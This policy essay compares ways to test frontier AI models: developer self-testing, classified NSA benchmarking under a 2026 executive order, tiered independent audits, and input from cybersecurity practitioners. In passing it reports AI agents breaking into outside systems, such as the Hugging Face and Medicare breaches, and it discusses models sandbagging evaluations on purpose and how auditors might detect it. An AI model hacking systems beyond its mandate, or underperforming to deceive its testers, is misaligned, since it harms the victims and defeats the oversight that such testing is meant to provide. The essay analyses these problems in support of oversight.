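A developer that finds its model too dangerous to release loses sales, and a competitor may release a similar model first. Yet the same developer runs the tests, decides whether the results meet its threshold and picks the people who check them. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) says that AI safety claims "still rely entirely" on evaluations that companies produce or on vendors that companies select. "Entirely" is an overstatement, because the UK AI Security Institute is neither a developer nor a vendor chosen by one, though it also relies on developers for early access.

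On the day of the accord, the New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. If the report is right, OpenAI's staff had the inside knowledge that the case for developer-led testing depends on, but it did not help because the executives did not act on it. The accord's board committee might catch a failure like this if the warnings reach it.

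Critics also object that a company can break these promises without penalty. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but Duball reported in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that the White House had announced no means of enforcing it. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, told Rubio-Licht that outside testers "can't change companies' behavior without a complementary suite of tools". She wanted measurement standards, a duty to fix deficiencies, and ways to tell the people affected when a model fails a check.

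An industry-controlled body can still have enforcement powers. The brokers' authority that Hassabis took as his model can fine its members and bar them from the business, under the supervision of a government regulator. A standards body with comparable powers would meet much of this objection while keeping the technical work close to the industry, but the accord doesn't give anyone such powers.

Developers respond that their reputations, their customers and the courts already discipline them. The accord says companies should develop AI "in a way that builds trust with customers and the public", and Huang told reporters that "safety is how trust is earned". A bank will hesitate to put a company's agent on its network if that company's agents have been breaking into other networks. Developers also face legal risk. Duball describes a class action against OpenAI over the Hugging Face break-in,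 and a warning in Anthropic's share prospectus that the company may face "significant and unpredictable legal claims".

Each of these pressures has gaps. Reputation works only when people find out what happened, which took a press report in the case of the German wiki site. Customers mainly care about harm to themselves, but the victims of a cyberattack or an epidemic may never have bought anything from the developer. Courts usually act after the damage is done, and Anthropic says it is unclear which laws would apply. The plaintiffs in the OpenAI case argue that a company cannot excuse a break-in by saying its agent acted autonomously. A win for OpenAI on that point would weaken the developers' claim that liability keeps them careful.

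Liability is also limited because a company cannot pay more than it owns. It gives a developer good reason to prevent break-ins, which are fairly common and can sometimes be traced to a particular model. But the developer has less reason to spend heavily on preventing a rare biological attack, because the damage could exceed the company's value and it might be impossible to prove that a model had helped.

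## The view that governments should do the testing, partly in secret

When an attack does more damage than a company can pay for, the public bears the rest, which is one reason to want public officials to test the most dangerous AI capabilities themselves. Some people who hold this view add that part of the testing has to be secret, and the United States has had a policy based on that idea since June 2026.

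### The case for government testers

An intelligence agency can have information about attackers that companies and academics cannot get, such as which foreign hacking groups are trying to get into power grids and where they keep getting stuck. Testers with that information can check whether a model would get such a group past the obstacle. Publishing the test would reveal to the group what the agency knows. Some biological work raises the same problem, because a test about engineered pathogens may draw on classified data.

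Government testers also have nothing to sell, unlike developers and the private testers who rely on them for business. Thurnherr, Trager and colleagues cite nine case studies of auditing in *Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?*, a memo whose lead writers include a co-director of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative. Public bodies, or private auditors they had appointed, tended to do more of the testing and judging where the risk was high and the information sensitive. The case studies also suggested that too much involvement by public bodies can make a system inefficient.

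Finally, a government can do more about a bad result than a private tester, who can tell the developer and perhaps the newspapers. It can order its own agencies to fix their systems, warn power companies and restrict exports. Car safety in the United States works this way. According to ABC News, the road safety agency crashes cars into walls, shares the data with the public and sets national standards. If the agency does the job badly, voters can punish the politicians in charge.

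### Which tests need a public body

Fewer tests depend on secret knowledge than one might expect. Thurnherr and colleagues first identify which organisations could write a given evaluation, then choose among them. An organisation needs expertise in the danger and in testing methods, enough access to the model, money, and security clearances if the material is classified. Among those that qualify, they prefer the one that can produce a working test fastest and has the right degree of independence, which matters more when the possible harm to outsiders is worse. If the best-qualified organisation has interests of its own, they ask whether a public body would notice if the organisation's test did not work, and how soon.

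They apply this to three cases. For a model that might give detailed instructions for an advanced biological weapon, they would have a public body write the test itself, because the work needs rare skills, deep access to the model and possibly classified data. For a model that might help a novice with information anyone can already find, they would have public bodies pay several outside groups to design uplift studies, and perhaps require companies to write some tests that others can verify. They propose the same approach for hacking tests in which the tester has no special access to the model's inner workings.

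By these criteria, the US government has its priorities nearly backwards, because its classified benchmark covers hacking but not biology. The memo is old for this field, though. It was written well before Mythos Preview, when the British institute was still called the AI Safety Institute. A test of whether a model can break into a well-defended power company probably depends more on secret knowledge than the tests the memo addressed. Even so, the criteria give no reason to keep every hacking test inside government.

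### Section 3 of Executive Order 14409

President Trump signed the order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, on 2 June 2026. Its third section gave the Treasury, the NSA and CISA 60 days to set up a testing scheme, in consultation with White House officials and NIST, the Commerce Department's standards agency. The order does not mention CAISI, the testing centre within NIST.

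Clause (a) calls for a "classified benchmarking process" to assess models' "advanced cyber capabilities", and for a threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The agencies build the process together, but the NSA's director makes "such a determination" after consulting the national cyber director, the president's science and technology adviser, CISA's director and others. The wording doesn't make clear whether the director sets the threshold or applies it to a particular model. Rosen and O'Brien, in *IAPS Reacts to the White House Executive Order*, think the director applies it, while the Federation of American Scientists, a policy research group, thinks the director does both.

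The agencies share their assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate", so a company may not learn how its own model did. Christopher Koopman, who runs the Abundance Institute, objects that a company can decline the program but not the label (Breaking Defense, 2026).

Clause (b) sets out the voluntary part. A developer can ask the government whether a model still in development counts as covered. The developer can then give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to "other trusted partners". This period ends when the partners get the model, which may be well before the public does. The government has to accept conditions on confidentiality, security and intellectual property.

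Developers and officials also choose the trusted partners together, with the aim of strengthening the security of critical infrastructure. Elsewhere, the order mentions rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities as operators that might use covered models, but it gives no criteria for choosing among them.

Under clause (c), nothing in the section authorises mandatory licensing, preclearance or permits for new models. Just Security pointed out that the president could not lawfully have created such a scheme without a statute. The order ends with a standard provision that it creates no legally enforceable rights, so a company that objected to the label could not sue on the basis of the order.

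Rosen and O'Brien, of the think tank the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, broadly welcomed the order as the beginning of institutions the country will need. They and their colleagues also found gaps. The threshold leaves out biological ability and the ability to speed up AI research. The order does not specify whether it covers models that a company keeps for its own use. It gives independent testers no apparent role, and government staff alone may not keep up. Even 30 days may be tight, because outside evaluators have struggled to reach firm conclusions in the time companies gave them.

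The Congressional Research Service raised more practical doubts in *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026). It warned that the scheme would leave gaps if a major developer stayed out, and that collecting sensitive model details in federal systems could attract attackers. It also noted that the order relies on existing budgets.

### How voluntary the scheme turned out to be

Ten days after the signing, the Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, which ended public access to them. On 26 June OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 to only a small group of partners, which its chief executive, Sam Altman, said was "at the request of the US government". By 8 July the administration had approved a broad launch. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that these interventions amount to licensing.

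The Center for American Progress leans left, but *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation, had reached the same view in June. Both are probably right about the effect: a company that has just seen a rival lose access to its own market will find it hard to refuse a government request. That holds even though the administration later lifted the restrictions on Anthropic and, as the Center for American Progress acknowledges, they may have been legitimate. The dispute also disrupted the government's own work, because parts of the NSA temporarily lost access to Mythos 5, according to Defense One.

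On 3 August the White House announced that it had finished the voluntary framework by the deadline. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) reported that officials would not say what was in it, who had seen it or when companies would start using it. The next day officials went through it with invited companies. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that only participants would get the details, so even a developer outside the process would have to guess at its contents.

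Officials also told developers that open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify, would stay outside the programme. This exemption is hard to defend on security grounds, because testing before release matters more for open models. A company can restrict a closed model after release, but it cannot take back weights that people have already downloaded. The exemption also matters because open models are not far behind. The AI Security Institute estimates that the leading ones match the hacking ability of closed models released four to seven months earlier.

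Industrial policy explains the exemption better. In Nextgov/FCW's *Top cyber official wants US open-source AI adopted worldwide* (2026), Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, said he wanted American open-source AI to become the world's preferred choice. He also defended the voluntary approach, arguing that a conventional regulation would be obsolete 48 hours after officials finished it. Rapid change is a good reason to make rules easy to revise, but it gives officials little reason to keep them secret.

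Later in August the NSA's deputy director, Tim Kosiba, made his remark about wanting access to "all the models". Defense One noted that "access" could mean using a company's service, running a copy on government computers or using a model to test the security of classified networks, so the remark did not show that the programme had started. On 10 September CBS News (2026) reported that the framework was still unpublished. It had still not been published on 13 October, when Conner (2026) asked in *The Many Open Questions* which models it covers and whether it stops companies from sharing models with foreign governments. Conner also wrote the Center for American Progress article, so the two pieces are not independent criticisms.

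In early December, news reports said that the NSA had asked AI companies to pause or narrow their research on cryptography. DiMolfetta (2026), in *NSA is teaming up with AI companies to tackle foreign spying threats*, reported on 8 December that the agency would not say whether it had made the request. The agency and the companies are working together more closely than in the spring. But outsiders cannot tell from the reported request or the work against foreign spying whether any model has been through the 30-day review.

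### The British institute, CAISSI and their joint work

The UK AI Security Institute, a directorate of the British government's science department, does research and testing. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) credits it with finding dozens of vulnerabilities in models before release and with attracting good technical staff for less than industry pays. Ten other countries have set up similar bodies. But the UK institute has no power to regulate companies or legally require them to hand over a model.

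That weakness became a practical problem in September. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, reported that the two companies would not give the institute their new models to test. It was Anthropic's second refusal within a month. The institute has since published results for GPT-6.2 Astra, a later OpenAI model, so it did not lose all access. Taylor (2026), in *The UK's AI Security Institute*, describes it as treading a delicate path as calls for regulation grow. The institute depends on companies' goodwill, so it has reason to be careful about joining those calls.

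Outsiders can at least read much of what the AI Security Institute finds. It published its early results for Mythos Preview and the stronger later ones, along with the limits of each test. Its dealings with ministers are sometimes public too. On 30 November the prime minister's office published a letter from the AI Security Institute (2026) to Andy Burnham.

CAISI also depends on voluntary agreements. Earlier agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI gave NIST access to major new models before and after release, and in May the centre signed agreements with three more companies. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) called this a sharp change for an administration that had put speed first. The centre also tests foreign models and is supposed to coordinate federal agencies on AI risks. No statute sets out these duties, and Transformer's *Making CAISI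 the AI agency we need* argues that a bigger budget alone may not give it the authority to carry them out.

The centre also published results until June. The pause in publishing was to last while officials implemented the order, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarised in Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. On 1 May the centre had published its evaluation of the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro, which the office of Senator Ted Budd, a Republican, cited as an example of how the centre publicly compares Chinese models with American ones. Budd praised the NSA's expertise and wanted it to work with the centre, with the centre's research published as far as possible.

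The centre still helps to develop tests that others announce. The chemistry questions it developed with Scale AI came out in October as DualChem, and FedScoop reports that they are meant to help agencies judge a model's risk in chemistry. This is one of the arrangements that Thurnherr and colleagues recommend, in which a public body brings in specialists and keeps oversight. It does not replace the reports, because people can know that the government has a good test without knowing how a model did on it.

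Under a memorandum that their governments signed in April 2024, the British and American bodies also jointly tested a version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before release and published the results. Working together lets each side check the other's methods and borrow its specialists, and a joint finding is harder for a company to dismiss. But neither body can require a company to provide a model or block a release. Either government can also withdraw its staff or stop publication, so joint testing is not a check on the governments themselves.

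CAISI now has less to contribute. Its budget is much smaller than the British institute's, and its acting director also runs NIST. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report in October that the administration planned to move three senior CAISI officials to the White House.

The secret framework makes cooperation harder still. In August Axios could not establish whether any foreign government would qualify as a trusted partner, and the British government did not answer its questions. The refusals Kelly described came roughly seven weeks later, and nobody outside the process can check whether they were related to the framework.

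Britain's arrangement with Canada is easier to assess because its terms are public. The Cabinet Office's *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership* (2026) lists sharing information on frontier risks and capabilities, working together on evaluation methods and technical standards, and possibly exchanging staff and coordinating evaluations. But Canada cannot give Britain access to unreleased American models. Thurnherr and colleagues suggest that institutes in countries with frontier developers might run the most sensitive evaluations for the others. Companies would then not have to give a model to ten governments, but the other nine would have to trust a test they could not repeat.

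### Objections to the NSA's role

Under the order, one agency makes the final decisions about both the standard and whether a model meets it. If its benchmark missed a dangerous ability, the model would be released without the label, and nobody outside the agency could rerun the test. The director has to consult other officials, but they all work for the same president. Tech Policy Press contrasts this with drug approvals, vehicle safety and environmental permits, where agencies combine published criteria, public comment and records that courts and journalists can eventually examine. The NSA could publish how it judges models in general and keep the tasks themselves secret. Attackers would learn little from that, and other experts could criticise the reasoning.

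The NSA also breaks into foreign networks. It set up its AI Security Center to understand threats to AI and help secure defence systems, according to Defense Daily's *NSA Consolidates AI Security Activities To Enhance Focus, Nakasone Says*. But Defense One cites New York Times reporting that the agency is trying out Mythos on the defences of US military networks and testing whether it can find weaknesses in Chinese, Russian, North Korean and Iranian networks. Both sides often run the same software, so an agency that reports a flaw to the manufacturer loses a way into foreign networks.

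In a well-known precedent, the NotPetya malware of 2017 spread partly through an exploit that the NSA is widely believed to have built and kept for its own use until someone leaked it. The executive order creates a clearinghouse, led by the Treasury, to check flaws and distribute patches, but nothing in section 3 requires the NSA to share what it finds during its 30 days with an unreleased model. The reported request about cryptography could mean that the agency wants new attacks for itself, or that it wants time to protect American systems, whose owners it has been urging to move faster to quantum-resistant encryption.

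The NSA is also a customer for the models it judges. A presidential memorandum of 5 June tells the national security agencies to work with industry to make the most advanced models "broadly available to national security professionals". The NSA has nothing to sell, but wanting to use these models could tempt it to go easy on a supplier or to press for favours in return.

Politics can also change a government tester's purpose. The Biden administration created CAISI's predecessor, the AI Safety Institute, in November 2023. When the Trump administration renamed it in 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick complained of "censorship and regulations" passed off as national security (Mitchell, 2026, *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*). This April the administration hired a director and removed him within days. His successor, Chris Fall, left after about three months (The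 Next Web, *Head of America's AI safety agency resigns after three months*). By then, spy agencies and the Commerce Department had been arguing over who should test models (Nextgov/FCW, 2026, *Anticipated executive order could give NSA a role*).

The Center for American Progress describes worse scenarios, in which a president could secretly make his own party's national committee a trusted partner and leave out the other party's, or hold back one company's model while letting a competitor release its own. There is no evidence that this has happened, but nothing in the public text would prevent it. The administration was also already in a bitter dispute with Anthropic when it restricted the company's models.

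One can answer that a public tester should be subject to elections, because elected governments are supposed to be able to redirect their agencies. But voters can only judge what they can see, so the more of the testing a government does in secret, the less it can claim to answer to the public for it. Keeping the test tasks secret would weaken that claim only somewhat, because the public could still judge the rules and the general results, but the United States has kept the rules secret as well.

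### Research centres as assessors

The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) proposes keeping the classified programme but dividing the work. The Defense Department would appoint federally funded research and development centres as assessors. These centres do long-term technical work for the government under agreements that restrict their work for anyone else. The proposal names four: MITRE's national security centre, a computing centre at the Institute for Defense Analyses, MIT's Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute. They take no money from the developers whose models they would assess, and they have worked on AI and cybersecurity before.

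Federal agencies would still make the final decision. This arrangement is modelled on FedRAMP, the US government's programme for approving cloud services, in which outside assessors examine a service and officials decide whether to authorise it.

According to the proposal, another assessor would add time and expense, but this would be manageable because the centres already have Pentagon contracts, secure buildings and technical staff. These resources address concerns about security better than concerns about time. If the centre took two weeks of a 30-day review, the NSA would have about two weeks left, unless they worked at the same time. The centres' staff would also need practice in eliciting the full capabilities of frontier models, which experience in conventional cybersecurity does not guarantee.

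Independence is a harder problem. The centres do not depend on developers, but they do depend on the Defense Department, which includes the NSA. An assessor whose contracts come from that department might catch a technical mistake but hesitate to say that the threshold was in the wrong place. The Federation of American Scientists' related proposal, *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration’s AI Agenda*, would put a new centre of this kind under the Commerce Department. That centre would be more independent of the NSA and could compete with industry for staff in a way that ordinary government offices cannot. But the government would have to build it from scratch, while the four existing centres could start much sooner.

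The Federation's other, cheaper remedy is for NIST, after consulting the NSA and CISA, to publish criteria for trusted partners based on what an organisation does. A water company that was turned down could then see why, and officials would find it harder to reward friends. The criteria would need careful drafting, because a detailed list of who qualifies might show attackers which organisations hold a powerful unreleased model. They also would not help a partner that lacks the staff to use the model. Jam Kraprayoon, a colleague of Rosen and O'Brien, warned that many hospitals have tight budgets and small security teams, and that giving them a powerful model will not by itself make them safer.

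## The view that independent auditors should check developers against common standards

Accountants inspect a company's private books and publish an opinion that investors can use without seeing the books. Some people want outside auditors to do the same for AI developers. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) makes the most detailed case. Miles Brundage, the lead author, used to run policy research at OpenAI. In January, Kahn (2026) reported in *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits* that Brundage had founded AVERI, a nonprofit, to campaign for such audits. Several of Brundage's 47 co-authors work for organisations that could win auditing business, including METR, Apollo Research and the product-testing company UL Solutions.

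### Why publication is not enough

When a developer reports that its model failed a hacking test, readers usually cannot tell how the company ran the test, whether the result would hold elsewhere, or whether the company withheld worse findings. Brundage and colleagues want companies to publish more. But safeguard details and the answers to a biological test can be dangerous to publish, so a company is often right to keep private the details that would settle an argument about its model. Most readers would also learn little from them, because only an expert can tell from a test log whether a model lacked an ability or the tester gave it too little time.

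On this argument, the public can have well-founded trust in a developer only if someone competent, with no stake in the answer, sees the private evidence and reports on it. The authors expect private evidence to matter more over time. Companies may keep their most dangerous systems for internal use, leaving outsiders no product to test. More capable models may also do badly in tests on purpose, known as sandbagging, which is hard to detect from a model's answers alone.

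Supporters of this view would rather not leave the work to governments. They argue that most governments struggle to hire specialists and keep up with the technology, though the UK AI Security Institute has hired well. They also argue that an official monopoly would concentrate power over AI in one institution. The secrecy of the American testing scheme since June supports this concern. Under their plan, private auditors would check developers, while governments would set minimum requirements for auditors and punish negligent ones.

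### What an audit would cover

An auditor would check a developer's claims and whether it follows its own policies, and would also compare its systems and practices with the law and industry best practice. The audits would cover deliberate misuse, such as cyberattacks and biological weapons; unintended system behavior; theft of models or data; and harms from people's interactions with AI, such as emotional dependence.

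Brundage and colleagues want auditors to examine the whole company because an accurate finding about one model can still mislead. An auditor might approve the flagship product while a customer has a special version with weaker filters. The company might add a new tool the week after the tests. A model that refuses a dangerous request in a chat might carry it out piece by piece when it works as an agent. A company might also protect its public service well but store the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) where a thief could copy them and run the model without safeguards.

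Auditors would therefore examine computing hardware and management as well as models. If a company's chips did much more work than its declared training runs required, either its records are poor or it has a model that the auditor has not seen. Auditors would also ask managers who can stop a release and whether staff skip steps under pressure. They could have asked OpenAI how soon it reads its agents' logs, which bears directly on the Medicare breach.

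The authors designed all this for closed models. Only part of it applies to open-weight ones.

### The four AI Assurance Levels

Audits differ in how much the auditor takes on trust. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) so that readers know how far to rely on an audit's conclusions. Audits at the two lower levels can catch mistakes, while those at the two higher levels are meant to catch deception too.

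An AAL-1 audit gives limited assurance about one system and usually takes a few weeks, but can take a few months. The auditor uses several versions of the model through an interface like the one customers have, can turn off the filters, and sees the model's written reasoning. The company also supplies an overview of its safeguards and written statements about training, which the auditor largely accepts. After running private tests, the auditor might report finding no evidence, in three weeks, that the system reliably helps with new kinds of cyberattack. This would not establish whether a more skilled tester would have found such evidence, whether staff follow the written procedures, or whether the company has other models. The paper counts METR's review of an Anthropic report on sabotage risk among the first AAL-1 audits. Some testers already get about as much time as an AAL-1 audit allows.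 In the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025), a developer reported that its longest continuous period of outside access before a release was between three and five weeks, with the safety filters off.

An AAL-2 audit, which gives moderate assurance, takes months at least. Auditors see some of the model's internals, samples of training and test logs, records of past incidents and release decisions, and the company's full written argument that the system is safe. They also interview staff in several departments, rerun a sample of the company's own tests, and check that the model they examined is the one customers are using. They can then say that the company tested the model as it described and followed its own release procedure. The audit should expose carelessness and selective use of favourable results. It will probably miss a secret training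 run, a long and careful effort to hide something, or problems in whatever the auditors did not sample.

At AAL-3, high assurance, the lead auditor stays for several years and may examine any system, decision or process. The auditor has complete access to every model, the training data, and internal messages about safety. Automated monitoring tracks changes, and a certificate is no longer valid once something important changes. The auditor could conclude that the company has not carried out any undisclosed training run above an agreed size. Someone who tampered with the monitoring or the supply of chips might still deceive the auditor.

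At AAL-4, very high assurance, auditing is continuous. Several separately chosen teams work from logs that nobody can alter without leaving a trace, inspect data centres at short notice, and take sample chips apart to look for tampering. They should be able to confirm that a company is keeping to an agreed restriction even if it is trying hard to cheat. Brundage and colleagues have in mind uses such as verifying an agreement between the United States and China. The auditors could still miss an entirely new method of evasion or an unknown flaw in the cryptography.

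The authors recommend AAL-1 for all frontier developers and, soon, AAL-2 for the leading ones. In January 2026 they thought AAL-2 could be ready by mid-2026, AAL-3 possibly in early 2027 and AAL-4 possibly in late 2027. The last two dates assumed large investments that had not yet begun.

### A biological claim at AAL-1 and AAL-3

Suppose a developer claims that its model gives novices no meaningful help with a biological weapon. Its evidence is an uplift study in which novices attempted a harmless substitute task. Of 50 novices using a search engine, 10 completed the task, and of another 50 using the model, 13 did.

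An AAL-1 auditor would put private questions about virology and laboratory work to the model with its filters off, have a few experts probe it, and read the company's account of the study. If the auditor found nothing alarming, it could report no evidence of meaningful help in the time available. But it would be relying on the company's word that the study's participants were novices, that the company had not run a second study with a worse result, and that the model in the study is the one on sale.

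An AAL-3 auditor could open the raw data, interview the people who ran the study and search internal messages for results that the company left out. The auditor could train the model further on biology to see what a determined user might get from it, and examine its internals for signs of sandbagging. In the computing records, the auditor might find another version, perhaps built for a drug company, with more biological capability and fewer filters. The auditor could then conclude that the developer reported its evidence honestly and completely, and that the claim holds for all its models. If the company later loosened a filter, the certificate would lapse until someone reviewed the change.

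Honest reporting would not make the claim true, though. The measured uplift here is 6 percentage points, but with groups this small the data fit anything from a loss of about 10 points to a gain of about 22. An auditor at either level could notice this and ask for a larger study. Even with a larger study and full access, biologists would have to judge whether the harmless task resembles the dangerous one, and somebody with the authority to set a common standard would have to decide how much help counts as "meaningful".

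### Rival designs

Scale AI's *AI Is Moving at the Speed of Innovation* (2026) proposes a narrower plan. Government agencies would name the risks they want to know about and supply experts. Outside firms would build and run the tests, and developers would provide early access under agreements. The agencies would interpret the results and warn whoever needs to prepare. Scale sells this kind of testing, has worked with the American testing centre since February 2025, and would be an obvious candidate for the contracts.

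Commercial interest aside, the plan has advantages. According to Scale, it needs no new law or agency, and it could cover foreign models. A Chinese company is unlikely to admit American auditors to its offices, but anyone can download an open-weight model and test it. However, access would still depend on developers' goodwill, and nobody would commission a test for a danger the government had overlooked. This could easily happen, since American officials left biology out of their classified benchmark. The plan also covers only models, so a company's security and management would go unexamined.

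Brundage and colleagues prefer a market of accredited private auditors under a supervisor. Their model is the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, a nonprofit that Congress created after the Enron accounting scandal to oversee financial auditors. An AI version would set standards, subject to final government approval, inspect auditors' work and withdraw accreditation from bad auditors. Its board would include many people from outside the AI and auditing industries, and several governments could appoint members. A think tank called interface has proposed something similar for Europe, with the EU's AI Office accrediting evaluators.

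A single public-interest body could instead do all the testing. The standards body that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were discussing in September would come close to this if it were independent of them. Developers could not shop around for a lenient auditor, and the public could compare companies because the same people would have tested them all with the same methods. But if the body's biological tests missed a dangerous capability, they would miss it in every developer's models. Brundage and colleagues want many auditors partly for this reason. The supervisor they propose could recover some of the comparability by having a second auditor repeat an audit and checking whether the results agree. A competitive market therefore looks like the better design if it has a strong supervisor, but a single body would probably be safer if it doesn't.

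### What the law asks of developers

The EU comes closest to requiring outside evaluation of dangerous capabilities. Its Code of Practice for general-purpose AI is one way developers can choose to show that they comply with the AI Act. Besides doing its own testing, a developer that signs the Code must have qualified independent evaluators test its most advanced models for risks that include cyberattacks and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces the text.

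A developer can skip outside evaluation in two cases. The first is when the new model is at least as safe, for the risk in question, as one that has already been through the process or was on the market before the Code. The developer makes this comparison itself, partly from quick benchmarks, but a flagship model that scores clearly higher than its predecessors should not qualify. The second is when the developer searched early for evaluators, for example with a public call open for 20 business days, and found nobody qualified. It must then allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

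Evaluators should get adequate information, computing power and time, and the Code considers at least 20 business days appropriate for most tests. The developer may not store or analyse the evaluators' test runs without permission. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) point out in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that what counts as enough access to the model remains vague. According to Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the AI Act's rules have applied to new general-purpose models since 2 August 2025. The European Commission was due to gain the power to enforce them a year later, including by demanding information or access or by recalling a model.

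California and New York require developers to disclose how they use outside evaluators, but don't require them to use any. California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026, and New York's amended RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The New York law, *An Act to amend the general business law* (New York State Senate, 2026), applies its main duties to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. These developers must publish and follow a framework that describes, among other things, how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks and the safeguards against them. When they release a new frontier model, they must summarise their risk assessments and the results, and state "the extent to which third-party evaluators were involved". The amendments aligned New York's law with California's, according to a summary by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, *NY Overhauls Transparency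 and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026).

A company that truthfully reported using no outside evaluators would seem to comply with New York's law. But if its framework promised outside tests and it skipped them, the state's attorney general could seek penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. The law therefore makes a developer's promises enforceable, but it may also encourage a cautious company to promise less.

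MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* reports that the original New York bill would have required large developers to hire auditors, and that California's AI policy working group had recommended audits. New York has begun preparing to enforce the final law, which omits that requirement. The state's registration portal for developers opened on 10 November, according to Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026). A week later, the attorney general announced a dedicated enforcement unit, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026).

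Illinois passed SB 315 this year, which requires frontier developers to have an independent audit every year from 2027, according to *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*, an article by Transparency Coalition, which lobbies for such laws. California has started with rules for auditors. In September Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 813, on criteria for designating independent verification organisations, and AB 1405, which creates a state register of AI auditors. Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026) reports that the register must exist by 1 January 2029, after which only registered auditors may carry out the audits that the laws cover. Illinois developers will therefore need auditors up to two years before California's register is due.

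### Objections and replies

The shortage of qualified people is the most pressing problem. An audit of a frontier developer needs specialists in AI evaluation, information security and management, and often in biology too, and many of those who know the field hold shares in AI companies. Small auditing firms might also turn down the most dangerous systems for fear that a developer would sue over a bad report. Brundage and colleagues propose letting a lead auditor hire specialists from several organisations, training academics, and giving some legal protection to auditors who follow good practice. These steps would take years to produce many experienced auditors. Brundage and colleagues also warn that demanding more audits than the market can supply leads to corner-cutting, which is a reasonable worry about Illinois. The EU avoids this problem by excusing developers who cannot find an evaluator,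 but their models then go without an outside test. The think tank interface argued for making outside assessment the default, partly on the grounds that assured demand would draw new evaluators into the market.

Critics can also ask what standards the auditors would apply. The paper concedes that existing laws set few substantive standards and mostly require companies to have some kind of safety policy. An auditor might therefore confirm that a developer had followed a weak policy. The Business Software Alliance, a trade association, opposed California's two audit laws because national and international standards are still developing and a separate state regime could add to the confusion. OpenAI supported both laws, though it also wants mandatory national requirements. Brundage and colleagues mention a proposal for governments to set a maximum level of risk for developers and let private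 bodies work out how to keep them below it. That would answer the objection in principle, but officials have not yet said how much uplift is too much in biology, which they would need to do first.

John Bailey is more cautious in AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) and calls mandated transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can follow. Disclosure laws are easier to write while standards are unsettled. They can also help prepare for audits, because an auditor needs specific public claims to check.

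Financial auditing offers evidence for both sides of the debate over whether audits become box-ticking. The Transparency Coalition cites the accounting firm Arthur Andersen, which collapsed after approving Enron's books, to show how much an auditor has to lose. But the risk of collapse did not stop the firm from approving them, and Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that conflicts of interest and attention to procedure over substance persisted after the reforms that followed. They propose keeping an audit's goals fixed while letting auditors choose and change their methods, with a supervisor checking the quality of the work. This should make audits harder to game, though it also makes them harder to compare. Who pays the auditor also matters, and at AAL-3 they would not allow the developer to fund the audit.

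Cost is a weaker objection, at least for large companies. The paper's very rough estimates are $300,000 to $600,000 for an AAL-1 audit, $1 million or more for AAL-2, and several million a year for the two highest levels. For the smallest company that New York counts as large, with revenue just above $500 million, an AAL-1 audit would cost about 0.1% of annual revenue, and a $5 million programme about 1%. These costs would be a much heavier burden for a small developer with a very capable model.

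The objection that audits would delay releases is harder to dismiss. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra 27 days after first warning that it might be dangerous, and the 20 business days in the EU Code would have taken up that whole period. An AAL-2 audit lasts months. Proponents reply that most of the work need not happen just before a release. Auditors could review security and management once or twice a year, monitor everyday changes automatically, and review each new model more briefly. That would work well for the parts of a company that change slowly, but nobody can test a new model's ability to hack or to help with a pathogen until the model exists, and a serious uplift study alone takes several weeks. For a model near a dangerous threshold, the developer would have to start outside testing during training or release the model later.

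## The view that cybersecurity practitioners should help design and judge the tests

An auditor can confirm that a developer ran a hacking test honestly without knowing whether the same attack would work on a real bank. People who defend networks for a living, or break into them with permission, can judge that better. Some of them think they should help write the tests and interpret the results.

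### What practitioners know

In most hacking tests, a model succeeds when it finds a flaw or captures a flag. Real attackers need a way in, and then have to explore an unfamiliar network, avoid notice long enough to reach something valuable, and turn it into money or damage. How much danger a model adds depends on which of these steps was holding attackers back. A model that can do a step changes little if criminals already do it easily with an ordinary script, but the same test score is much more worrying if the step used to take a rare specialist.

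Practitioners do different jobs, and each job gives them different knowledge. Consider a recent break-in at an internet provider, which Microsoft linked to a tool called CyberStrikeAI. According to The Hacker News' *Microsoft Details AI-Assisted ISP Attack That Compromised Three Peer Servers* (2026), the intruder got into subscriber records and, within 13 minutes, planted remote-control programs on three servers.

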